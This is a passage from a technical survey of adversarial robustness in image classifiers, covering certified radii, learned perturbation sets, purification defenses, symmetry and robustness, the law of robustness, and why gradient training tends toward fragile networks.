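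Those radii correspond to larger ones on full-size images. Shrinking a 224 by 224 photograph to 64 by 64 by averaging divides the length of any change by at least 3.5, so a radius of 1.0 for the small image guarantees a radius of 3.5 for the large one. If the small test images came from such averaging, a classifier that first shrinks its input would have a certified accuracy of about 33% at radius 3.5. The best figure in the ImageNet table at radius 3.0 is 29%. At smaller radii, shrinking loses too much detail. The same calculation gives 38% at radius 1.75, while DensePure reaches 42% at radius 2.0.

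### Learning the perturbation set

Fog, blur or a change of lighting can move an image much farther than any of these certified radii, and no simple formula describes all such changes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the perturbation set from pairs of images, one clean and one altered. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder summarizes the alteration as a list of numbers z and a generator g recreates the altered image from z and the clean image x. After rescaling z, the perturbation set is

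S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This reduces a complicated set of images to a ball of z values. For a fixed x, the generator followed by the classifier is a single function of z. Proving that this function returns the same label throughout the ball proves that the classifier gives that label to every image in S(x).

Smoothing adds noise to z, takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the images g(z + noise, x), and guarantees that the winning label does not change as z moves within some radius. These votes use the clean image x, but a deployed system receives only the altered image x′ = g(z, x) and can vote only over g(noise, x′). The two votes agree if applying one change after another is the same as adding their z values. Shifts have this property, since moving an image two pixels and then three is the same as moving it five. A learned generator may not, so the guarantee may not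 apply to the deployed system.

The guarantee also covers only images the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter prove that successful training brings some image in the set close to each altered training image. The main step is an averaging argument. If the average squared error over a Gaussian cloud of z values is e, and the ball contains 95% of the cloud, then some z in the ball has error at most e/0.95. Otherwise, the points in the ball alone would make the average exceed e.

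Wong and Kolter checked coverage on test images, using the 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10 at their highest severity. The average error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error per pixel value, which they give as an example of a distance, a real corrupted image is typically at a Euclidean distance of about 3.9 from the nearest image in the set. A classifier could therefore be robust on the whole set and still fail on real fog. Guaranteeing robustness on real corruptions would take an additional certificate with a radius of about 3.9 around every image in the set, far larger than the radii certified above for CIFAR-10.

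Half of the encodings of corrupted images lie within 3.9 of the center, and a quarter lie beyond 10.2, the largest ε tested. A larger ball covers more corruptions but may also include images in which the object is no longer recognizable.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last two columns are attack accuracies against changes in the learned set.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
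|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Against small Euclidean changes | 90.8 | 74.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| On random images from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Against the worst images in the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on random or worst-case images from the set gave almost the same accuracy under ordinary corruption, but worst-case training was 12 points more accurate against the stronger attack. Both methods also reached about 90% accuracy on three corruptions absent from training, so the learned set is useful beyond the changes it was built from.

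For lighting, Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the materials in them. Compared with training directly on the differently lit photographs, adversarial training on the learned set raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

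### Purification without a proof

Other defenses clean the input with a generative model and classify the result once, without certifying anything. One type searches the images a generator can produce for the one closest to the input. These images form a curved surface, and projection onto it can move nearby inputs much farther apart, which projection onto a subspace never does. If two parts of the surface lie 0.2 apart, a change slightly longer than 0.1 can move the closest image from one part to the other. An adversary can also move along the surface to an image that the classifier mislabels.

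Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure add noise to the input, remove it with a diffusion model and classify the result. If the added noise is Gaussian with a fixed level σ, the smoothing theorem gives these defenses some guarantee. For example, if σ = 0.5 and a single run labels an unaltered CIFAR-10 image correctly 90% of the time, a run is still correct at least 61% of the time after a change of length 0.5. But the usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes every pixel value by up to 0.031, which can add up to a length of 1.7, and the theorem then guarantees a success rate of less than 2%. Only experiments support any higher accuracy against that attack.

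Some purifiers lack even this guarantee. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes one, called Divide-and-Conquer, that adds more noise to the regions that a network's attention map highlights. An adversary who alters the image can alter the map and therefore the noise. The smoothing theorem does not allow the noise to depend on the input in this way.

Testing a purifier with an attack can easily overestimate its robustness. Each run of the purifier uses different random noise and many denoising steps, so the gradient from one run may not be useful for attacking the next. A stronger attack computes gradients through every denoising step and averages them over many runs. Chen and colleagues cite several studies of such defenses and conclude that purifiers typically leave some of the adversarial change in the image, which can still mislead the classifier.

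*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reran the purifier Divide-and-Conquer on 256 ImageNet images and got 69.5% instead of the published 74.5%. For another purifier, SSNI, it got 72.3% instead of 70.3%. Both differences are within sampling error, but a better attack could lower even a reproduced figure.

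## Using transformations that leave the label unchanged

A guarantee over a learned perturbation set depends on how well the generator imitates real changes. Shifts and rotations need no generator, because an exact rule describes them. If such a rule is built into a classifier, every certificate for that classifier covers more inputs. Researchers disagree about whether building in the rule also makes the classifier harder to fool with small pixel changes.

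### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier f is invariant under a transformation g if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x. An image classifier, for example, should be invariant under small shifts. Other predictions should change along with the input. If a model predicts the force on each atom of a molecule and the molecule rotates, the predicted forces should rotate with it. Such a model is equivariant:

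f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged. The theory assumes that the transformations form a group, so combining any two gives another in the group, and each has an inverse in the group. The orbit of x is the set of all its transformed copies.

Few transformations of a pixel grid meet this condition exactly. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, but rotating it by 10 degrees requires interpolation, which blurs the image, so rotating it back does not restore the original. A shift loses the pixels that leave the frame, unless it is cyclic and they re-enter on the opposite side.

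The symmetry must also suit the task. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, point out that ignoring rotation may be desirable for images of cell nuclei but makes a handwritten 6 indistinguishable from a 9.

### Certifying every transformed copy

Suppose a classifier f is invariant under a group of transformations, and a certificate proves that f assigns the same label to every point in a ball around x. Take any input x′ that some g in the group moves into the ball. Then f(x′) = f(g·x′) by invariance, and f(g·x′) = f(x) by the certificate. The guarantee therefore covers every transformed copy of the ball. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) call this an orbit-based certificate. It works with any method of certifying the original ball.

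If the transformations preserve distances, the copies of the ball around x have the same radius r and are centered on the copies of x. Adding them does not enlarge the ball around x. For example, rotations and rearrangements of pixels do not change the length of x, so scaling x up until it is longer by r gives an input that is at least r away from every copy of x and outside every ball. The enlarged certificate covers many long changes, but the shortest change it misses still has length r.

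The classifier's true robustness behaves the same way. If a change δ fools an invariant classifier at x, the transformed change has the same length and fools it at g·x. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) note in *Can we have it all?* that the strongest attack of a given size therefore succeeds equally often on original and transformed images.

### What smoothing gains from a known invariance

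Schuchardt and Günnemann applied this idea to point clouds, which are lists of points in two or three dimensions. They proved that randomized smoothing keeps a base classifier's invariance under shifts, rotations, reflections and reordering of the points, provided that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Rotating a cloud and then adding such noise gives the same distribution as adding the noise first and then rotating.

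For shifts, a change Δ is safe if it is shorter than r after subtracting the average movement of the points. Moving each of 1,000 points by 1 unit in the same direction is a change of length 32, but the certificate covers it even if r is tiny. The certified region is a cylinder, like that of a projected classifier, with no limit in three directions and radius r in the other 2,997. For rotations, a change is safe if the altered cloud is less than r from the original after being turned to match it as closely as possible.

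Schuchardt and Günnemann added a random change of length 0.1 to each cloud, rotated the result by up to 10 degrees, and used noise with σ = 0.1. The standard smoothing certificate covered almost no inputs at 2 degrees, while the orbit-based certificate covered nearly the same share at every angle. The standard certificate fails because the clouds are so large that even a small rotation moves them too far. Clouds made from MNIST digits have an average length of 10.67, so a rotation of 2 degrees moves them by about 0.37. This is more than the radius of 0.32 that a unanimous vote certifies with the 10,000 noisy copies used here.

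They also worked out the strongest guarantee that can be proved from the vote share and the invariance together. In standard smoothing, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary. Some flat boundaries are unaffected by shifts, and the orbit-based certificate is the best possible for shifts. No flat boundary is unaffected by all rotations, so rotation invariance rules out the standard worst case and allows a strictly stronger certificate.

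The stronger certificate can improve greatly on the standard one when the noise is much larger than the data cloud. For a cloud of length 0.01, with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 80%, the standard certificate allowed the cloud to grow by a length of 0.4, and the stronger one allowed 0.73. At realistic noise levels, this advantage disappeared. In the rotation experiment, the stronger certificate covered no input that the orbit-based one missed.

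### Predictions that should change with the input

When the right output rotates with the input, a certificate that the output stays constant would guarantee a mistake. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the transformation before comparing outputs. They call a prediction robust if

distance( f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′) ) ≤ δ

for every x′ within ε of x and every g in the group. If the model is exactly equivariant, then g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′), so g drops out and only the ordinary condition remains. An ordinary certificate is therefore enough. For instance, a certificate that an equivariant model withstands changes to a few edges of a network graph also covers every renumbering of the graph's nodes.

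They tested this on forces in eight kinds of molecules, using an equivariant model and a form of smoothing that preserves equivariance. For changes of up to 2 femtometers in the atoms' positions, the average certified limit on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average test error. But these changes are extremely small, at most about 1/50,000 of the length of a carbon-hydrogen bond.

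The argument fails for a model that is only approximately equivariant, because g no longer cancels. *Certified World Models* (2026) adds a converse, that a model whose prediction error is constant over orbits must be equivariant. The paper concludes that a network without built-in symmetry cannot offer such a guarantee by construction.

### Gains from rotation and scale layers

Built-in symmetry helps against attacks that use the same symmetry. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks resisted geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet much better than ordinary networks. The symmetry has to match the attack closely. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) uses ImageNet to compare strict and relaxed versions of a network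 invariant to cyclic shifts. Strict invariance helped most against cyclic shifts, while the two versions performed more alike against cropping and shifts by fractions of a pixel.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that symmetry also helps against arbitrary small changes to pixels, which are the subject of the dispute. They start from a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. They add a second branch, parallel to the first layer, that applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. A third branch processes the image at several sizes. The network joins the outputs of all the branches. A cascaded design, which applies the layers one after another, was less robust.

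The table gives attack accuracy in percent when the adversary may change each pixel value by up to 0.01. For the second column, Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images that already had one of 19 corruptions, such as fog or blur, and averaged the results.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| With rotation branch | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| With rotation and scale branches | 29.6 | 3.0 |

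The network that did best on CIFAR-100 did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted images. These figures combine corruption with an attack, so they do not measure robustness to corruption alone.

Without adversarial training, a ten-layer network whose layers were all rotation-equivariant did surprisingly well. It kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same attack size and 52.4% at 0.03, compared with 67.0% and 54.0% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. But Wang and colleagues used only two attacks, and both follow the network's gradients, which can be misleading. True robust accuracy could therefore be much lower.

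Their theory does not explain the gains. It proves that the gradient of the class margin is equally steep at every rotated copy of an image, but it could be very steep at all of them. The proof then equates the steepest gradient in a ball with the gradient at its center, although symmetry does not constrain the gradient at the other points in the ball.

A second theorem compares small changes along an orbit with small changes that move off it. With only four rotations, an orbit consists of separate points, so no small change can stay on it. The claims of better certified robustness also rely on CLEVER, which only estimates robustness.

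### Losses from shift invariance

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, using a simple example. One class contains a single image with d pixels, all zero except for one white dot of value 1. The other class contains the same image with a black dot of value −1 in place of the white one. The two images are a distance of 2 apart, so a flat boundary midway between them is a distance of 1 from each.

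Now require a linear classifier to give every cyclic shift of an image the same label. Let w be a vector of length 1 at right angles to its boundary. Averaged over all shifts of an image x, the inner product with w is

(Σwᵢ)(Σxᵢ)/d.

The sum of the entries of w is at most √d, so the averages for the two classes differ by at most 2/√d. The best such classifier uses only the image's average brightness, and each dot image lies 1/√d from its boundary. For 28 by 28 pixels, that distance is 1/28, or 0.036. Brightening every pixel of the black-dot image by slightly more than 0.0013 changes its label.

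Singla and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, infinitely wide two-layer networks learn these boundaries. A fully connected network, in which every neuron receives every pixel, learns the boundary at distance 1, while a shift-invariant convolutional network learns the one based on brightness. Real networks trained on the two images behaved similarly.

They found the same pattern on real images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant ones on unaltered images, but more accurate under attack. In another experiment on MNIST, they varied only how far the image wrapped around at its edges. As the wrapping increased, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, but robustness to attack fell.

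On ImageNet, AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than the other convolutional networks. But these networks differ in many other ways, so the wrapping experiment is better evidence.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar trade-off for rotations. Training with larger random rotations made both ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks more invariant to rotation, but also more vulnerable to attacks on pixels. Adversarial training had the reverse effect.

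*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that such a conflict is unavoidable for one artificial dataset. On this dataset, a classifier can rely on one strong feature, which a small shift or rotation can hide among others, or on many weak features, which small pixel changes can overwhelm.

### Why the results differ

The two sides test different transformations. Singla and colleagues compare networks with and without shift invariance. Wang and colleagues start from a convolutional network, which is already roughly shift-invariant, and add rotations and changes of scale. A 28 by 28 image has 784 cyclic shifts but only four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, so shift invariance is a much stronger requirement.

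Measured robustness also depends on which images are used to test it. Chen and Zhu prove in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2023) that, for distance-preserving transformations, a linear network with built-in symmetry learns the same boundary as a fully connected one trained on all transformed copies. If both are trained only on the original images, the network with built-in symmetry has a wider margin on the transformed copies.

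The two dots illustrate this. The table gives the distance to the boundary for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

| Classifier | Dot in its original place | Dot moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary between the two images | 1 | 0 |
| Flat boundary based on brightness | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Nearest shifted copy | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first classifier uses only the pixel where the dot was during training, so a dot anywhere else lies exactly on its boundary. The third classifier, which is not in either paper, assigns an input to the class with the nearest shifted copy. It is fully shift-invariant, and because a white dot and a black dot at different pixels are √2 apart, it withstands any change shorter than 0.71 at every image size. In this example, invariance reduces the achievable radius from 1 to 0.71, and the flat boundary causes the rest of the loss.

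Another experiment by Singla and colleagues supports this explanation. They built two datasets in 2,000 dimensions and measured the average length of the shortest successful attack. When each class contained 50 random perpendicular vectors, this length was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. When the classes contained sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, the shift-invariant network did better, with an average length of 0.272 against 0.129 for the fully connected network.

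Shifting a wave gives a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so the shifted copies add no new dimensions, while the shifts of even one random vector can span the whole space. The waves all have an average of zero, so no flat shift-invariant boundary can separate them, and the network must have learned a curved one.

Adding transformed copies to each class can reduce the distance between classes but never increase it, and no invariant classifier can guarantee a radius larger than half the resulting distance. If the natural images of each class already include their transformed copies, the distance does not change, and requiring invariance does not reduce the radius that can be guaranteed. If a 180-degree rotation turns a 6 into a 9, the distance falls to zero, and no rotation-invariant classifier can label both correctly.

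## Whether training finds the robust classifier that the data allow

Even when the data allow a robust classifier, training may not find it, as happened in Gilmer and colleagues' experiments with concentric spheres. The network may have too few parameters, gradient training may tend toward a fragile solution, or the search may be too hard for any practical algorithm.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate robustness to the size of the model. Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters and one output learns from N training inputs in n dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1, and the labels contain random noise. If the model fits the labels so closely that it must be fitting some of the noise, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of the order of

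√(N·n/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. With p = N, which is about enough parameters to fit N labels, L is of the order of √n, or 55 for n = 3,072. Keeping L constant takes about N·n parameters, n times as many.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for any function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value at a random input differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−nt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of them.

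The proof is simplest with random labels of 1 and −1. The values of a single function with Lipschitz constant L cluster around their mean, so they cannot often be near 1 and also often be near −1. For at least one of the two labels, the function therefore comes near it with probability at most about exp(−n/L²). Roughly half of the inputs have that label, so the function fits all N labels with probability at most about exp(−Nn/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like about eᵖ different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if eᵖ·exp(−Nn/L²) is not tiny. This requires L² to be at least about Nn/p.

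The bound cannot be improved much. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie at least 1 apart, so one can place a smooth bump of the right sign on each training input. This takes N(n + 1) numbers and keeps L constant.

But the bumps are useless for new inputs. On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, isoperimetry forces any function with L = 1 to stay within 0.05 of its median on over 99% of points, so a smooth function cannot separate two large classes there. In a mixture, a smooth function can take a different value on each component, but that may need few parameters. Memorizing noisy labels smoothly requires the N·n parameters.

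Bubeck and Sellke point out that the noise assumption is necessary, because without noise even a small model might contain a smooth, perfect classifier. For example, the rule that separates the concentric spheres has a single parameter. They also note that the bound does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise.

### Which dimension counts

The intrinsic dimension d can replace n if the inputs lie on a manifold that curves enough in every direction, as a sphere does. A sphere of radius r behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions. Nobody knows whether photographs lie on such a manifold.

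Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless offer some estimates, which they call highly speculative. For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, an effective dimension between 15 and 150 implies that a robust classifier needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and get 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggest that robust ImageNet models may simply need to be larger.

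That suggestion depends on the assumed dimension. If the dimension is 43, the highest neighbor-based estimate for ImageNet, 14 million images require only about 0.6 billion parameters, and those networks had already reached that size.

### Constants and weaker assumptions

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives the law with explicit constants. For p = N and n = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10, the resulting lower bound on L is only about 0.05. Any function that takes the values 1 and −1 at two points √2 apart must already have an L of at least 1.4. At this dimension, the proven law therefore describes how L scales but gives no useful number.

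Peter also extends the bound to inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The bound stays the same as long as the model has no more than a few parameters per training input. It weakens for larger models, and about N·√n parameters may be enough to keep L constant. Ignoring constant factors, that is 55 parameters per image instead of 3,072. Peter proves that this weakening does occur for some distributions, at least for extremely large models.

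*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about tails. As Peter explains, the bound then loses the factor n and becomes √(N/p), which is not very informative once there are as many parameters as training inputs.

Making a model larger is not enough to make it robust either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues showing that models that learn only the weights on fixed random features remain fragile at every size.

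### The average distance to the boundary

A large Lipschitz constant shows that a function is steep somewhere, perhaps far from any natural image. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore study class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite family of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of their number, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the family, its class stability is at most of the order of

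√(p/(N·n)).

For p = N and n = 3,072, this is about 0.018, ignoring constants.

On a single isoperimetric distribution, however, concentration of measure already limits the average distance to the order of 1/√n for any classifier that gives each label to half of the inputs, regardless of how many parameters it has. The theorem requires p ≥ N, so its bound never falls below that order. Extra parameters can raise the average distance much further only if the data form separate components, and von Berg and colleagues say their results extend to such mixtures.

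For infinite families, they instead bound the average score divided by the Lipschitz constant, which is the average radius that the margin-over-Lipschitz method can certify. The classifier itself may therefore be more robust.

The experiments used networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. The average length of the shortest successful attack grew with width and eventually leveled off. Convolutional networks and networks with step functions also became more stable with size. A stronger attack might find shorter changes, and the experiments do not test whether N·n parameters are necessary. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so many of the measured distances are for images that the network already mislabels.

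### Why training adds up cluster centers

Even a network of unlimited size can end up fragile. Suppose the data form K tight clusters whose centers μ₁, …, μ_K have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Half of the clusters belong to class 1 and half to class −1, and y_k is the class of cluster k. A simple classifier adds up the signed centers and uses the sign of

Σ y_k⟨μ_k, x⟩.

At a center of class 1, this score is 1. An adversary can bring it to zero by lowering each of the K terms by 1/K, a change of length only 1/√K, or 0.1 for K = 100. Assigning each input to its nearest center is far more robust, because the centers are √2 apart and changing a center's label takes a perturbation of length at least about 0.71.

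Gradient training tends toward the first classifier. A known theorem covers ReLU networks that have no biases in the deeper layers and are trained with the logistic loss. If training continues indefinitely with very small steps after such a network fits every training label, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of this problem: find the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 for its own class. At a stationary point, no small adjustment gives a first-order improvement, but a better solution may exist.

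For the clusters, a network can solve this problem with one neuron per class or one neuron per cluster. In a two-layer network, a neuron with input weights w and output weight v adds (‖w‖² + v²)/2 to the total, which is at least ‖w‖·|v|. With K = 100, a neuron that sums the 50 centers of its class adds √50, so the two classes add about 14 in total. A neuron for a single cluster adds 1, so the 100 clusters add 100. Minimizing the total therefore favors the sums, although they put the boundary much closer to the data.

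This comparison does not prove which solution training reaches. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, every stationary point is fragile for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. Suppose there are N inputs of length √n, with a fixed share in each class, and take the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1). Moving each input a distance of about √(n/N) flips its label, where class 1 inputs move against the direction of this sum and class −1 inputs move along it. The direction depends only on the training data, so it works for every such network.

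Vardi and colleagues also construct a robust network with one neuron per training input. Each neuron's bias keeps it inactive except near its own input, and the network is robust to changes on the order of √n.

Their proof covers only the training inputs and requires a small dataset, with at most 1,024 inputs in 3,072 dimensions even if the inputs are exactly perpendicular. In their experiments, though, the same change flipped almost all labels in much larger datasets.

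Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) remove both restrictions in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data come from Gaussian clusters, and the training set may be arbitrarily large. They prove that the trained network labels new inputs correctly, but a change to an input much smaller than the distance between clusters flips its predictions, even though a robust two-layer network exists.

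The assumptions remain strict. The centers have length √n, or about 55 in 3,072 dimensions. If they are exactly perpendicular and each cluster has a radius of about 1, the printed condition allows at most nine clusters. If each cluster's radius is about as large as its center is long, the condition allows none. Frei and colleagues' result covers clusters that wide only in very high dimensions.

### Changing the activation function or the labels

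In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) change the outcome of training by replacing the ReLU with a neuron that raises the ReLU's output to a power q and divides it by ‖w‖^(q−1). With q = 1, it is an ordinary ReLU. The table extends the 100-cluster comparison above to larger values of q.

| Power q | One neuron per class | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 100 |
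| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 707 | 100 |

At q = 3, small starting weights tend to produce separate clusters. Min and Vidal attribute the change to the early phase of training. If the starting weights are tiny, each neuron first turns and only later grows. A center pulls on an active neuron with a strength proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power q − 1. Suppose the cosines for two centers of the same class are 0.4 and 0.2. With q = 1, both pull equally, and the neuron turns toward their average. The closer center pulls four times as strongly when q = 3 (0.16 versus 0.04), so the neuron turns toward that center.

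They prove that with q of at least 2 and one neuron per cluster, the classifier withstands changes of length up to almost 0.71, as nearest-center classification does. The power contributes to this robustness by shrinking small activations. With ordinary ReLUs and no biases, an adversary could flip the label with a change of length 0.14 that activates all 50 neurons of the wrong class by 0.02 each. Squaring reduces each of those contributions to 0.0004.

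The claim that training finds this classifier is a conjecture. Min and Vidal prove the preference for single centers only for the early phase of training, and only when the training inputs are the centers themselves. Their experiments support the conjecture beyond that case. On ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, a network with q = 1 learned the two class averages, while one with q = 3 learned all ten centers and was much more robust.

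They also trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, a task in which each digit forms a natural cluster. Networks with larger q kept more accuracy under attack and were slightly more accurate on unaltered images. However, their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain in robustness. A large q also makes many activations and gradients nearly zero, so tests with gradient attacks may overstate this gain.

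More detailed labels are another remedy. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a similar setting, gradient descent averages the clusters of each class. If the training labels identify the cluster, gradient descent learns the clusters separately, and the resulting two-class network has the best possible robust radius. A neuron that sums several clusters cannot distinguish them, so the network must separate them to predict the more detailed labels. Training on breeds rather than on the label "dog" might have a similar effect.

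Gradient training is not always biased toward fragile classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that gradient descent tends to find classifiers that divide the input space into few connected regions. With fewer regions, inputs may lie farther from the decision boundary.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Random starting weights can leave a network sensitive to off-manifold changes, as was the earlier classifier that used the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies a two-layer network trained on data in a linear subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's input weights by a weighted sum of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace. The part of the weights at right angles to the subspace therefore keeps its random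 starting value. This part has no effect on natural data, but an adversary can use it to change the network's output by moving an input off the subspace.

Let ℓ be the number of dimensions outside the subspace, and suppose that k of the network's m neurons are active at an input. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with the usual starting weights, the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

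√(k·ℓ/(2·m·n))

with high probability. They find that 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in that subspace, ℓ would be 2,856, and with half of the neurons active the gradient would be at least 0.48. If the slope stayed the same, a change of length about 2 would bring a score of 1 to zero. An input with pixel values of size 1 has a length of about 55.

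A second theorem proves that an adversarial example exists at a distance proportional to the network's score and to √(n/ℓ). A steep gradient alone does not guarantee one, because the slope may change as the input moves. The theorem requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of neurons, and with ℓ = 2,856 it covers networks of at most eight neurons. Moving along a single direction produces an adversarial example for every input in the subspace.

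The intrinsic dimension matters less than this scaling may suggest. Once most directions lie outside the subspace, shrinking it further hardly makes the attack easier. For example, reducing the subspace from 216 dimensions to 13 lowers √(n/ℓ) only from 1.04 to 1.002.

Melamed and colleagues offer two remedies: starting from smaller weights, which reduces the gradient outside the subspace in proportion, and L2 regularization, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After T steps with step size η and penalty λ, regularization has multiplied the part of the weights outside the subspace by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With ηλ = 0.0001, shrinking this part 78-fold, enough to keep the gradient outside the subspace below 1/√n, takes about 44,000 steps. Projecting every input onto the subspace eliminates that gradient entirely.

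Experiments with three-layer networks used points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. Networks with smaller starting weights in the first layer were more resistant to unrestricted attacks and to attacks outside the subspace containing the data. Attacks inside that subspace worked almost as well as they did with larger starting weights.

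### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that leftover starting weights cannot be the main cause, because as training continues indefinitely, the learned weights grow without limit and the leftover part becomes negligible by comparison. But Melamed and colleagues point out that real training stops much earlier because the gradients become tiny.

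In Haldar and colleagues' model, the clusters all vary within the same d directions, but each cluster also has its own random shift in all n dimensions. The shifts differ between clusters, so they carry information about the class, and training uses them. An adversary can then change the predicted label by moving an input in directions in which no cluster varies. These directions help distinguish the classes, unlike those in Melamed and colleagues' proof.

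Haldar and colleagues prove upper bounds on the changes needed. As the gap n − d grows, the bound on the Euclidean length outside the common directions falls and then levels off, while the bound on the largest change to any pixel approaches zero. Much of this difference arises because a change of length 1 spread evenly over n pixels alters each by only 1/√n. The printed assumptions do not allow n to grow without limit while d stays fixed, because one requires the variance of the shifts to be at most about d/n and another requires it to exceed a constant divided by d.

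The experiments do not depend on those assumptions. In simulations, smaller starting weights and L2 regularization improved robustness only slightly. Haldar and colleagues also added gray borders of different widths to MNIST digits, which increases the ambient dimension without adding information. Wider borders made the trained networks easier to fool, until the effect leveled off. The borders do not make a robust classifier harder to construct, because one can crop them out and apply the original network, but training does not find this solution.

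In one experiment with photographs of dogs and churches, increasing the resolution from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels raised the neighbor-based estimate of intrinsic dimension only from 21 to 23, but attacks with the same limit per pixel became more successful. Part of the effect may arise because the same limit allows changes with five times the Euclidean length at the higher resolution.

### Low dimension without a trade-off

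Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) cite a CIFAR-10 model with 85% accuracy on unaltered images, about 10 points below the best ordinary models of the time, and 60% robust accuracy when each pixel value may change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They prove that this trade-off can disappear when the data have few dimensions.

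In their model, d hidden numbers z determine an image of n pixel values. A matrix W maps z to n numbers, and a function that rises at some minimum rate is then applied to each number separately. The two classes have Gaussian distributions of z with different means. Let s be the smallest nonzero singular value of W, which is the least that W stretches any hidden direction. A change of length ε to the image shifts z by at most a constant times ε/s. If ε/s approaches zero as n grows, the robust risk of the most accurate classifier approaches its ordinary error rate.

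For example, let d = 13 and n = 3,072, with no further function after W. If every pixel has variance 1 within a class and W stretches all hidden directions equally, the stretch factor is √(n/d), or 15.4. A change of length 1 to the image then shifts z by at most 0.065. If the class means are 2 apart in z, the most accurate classifier has an error rate of 15.9% and a robust risk of 17.5%. With d = n, the robust risk would be 50%. When the variance per pixel is fixed, W stretches each hidden direction more if there are fewer of them, so the adversary needs a longer change to the image to shift z by the same amount.

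More pixels do not help in the same way if the adversary may change every pixel value by up to ε. The corresponding ratio in this example is ε√d, which does not depend on n.

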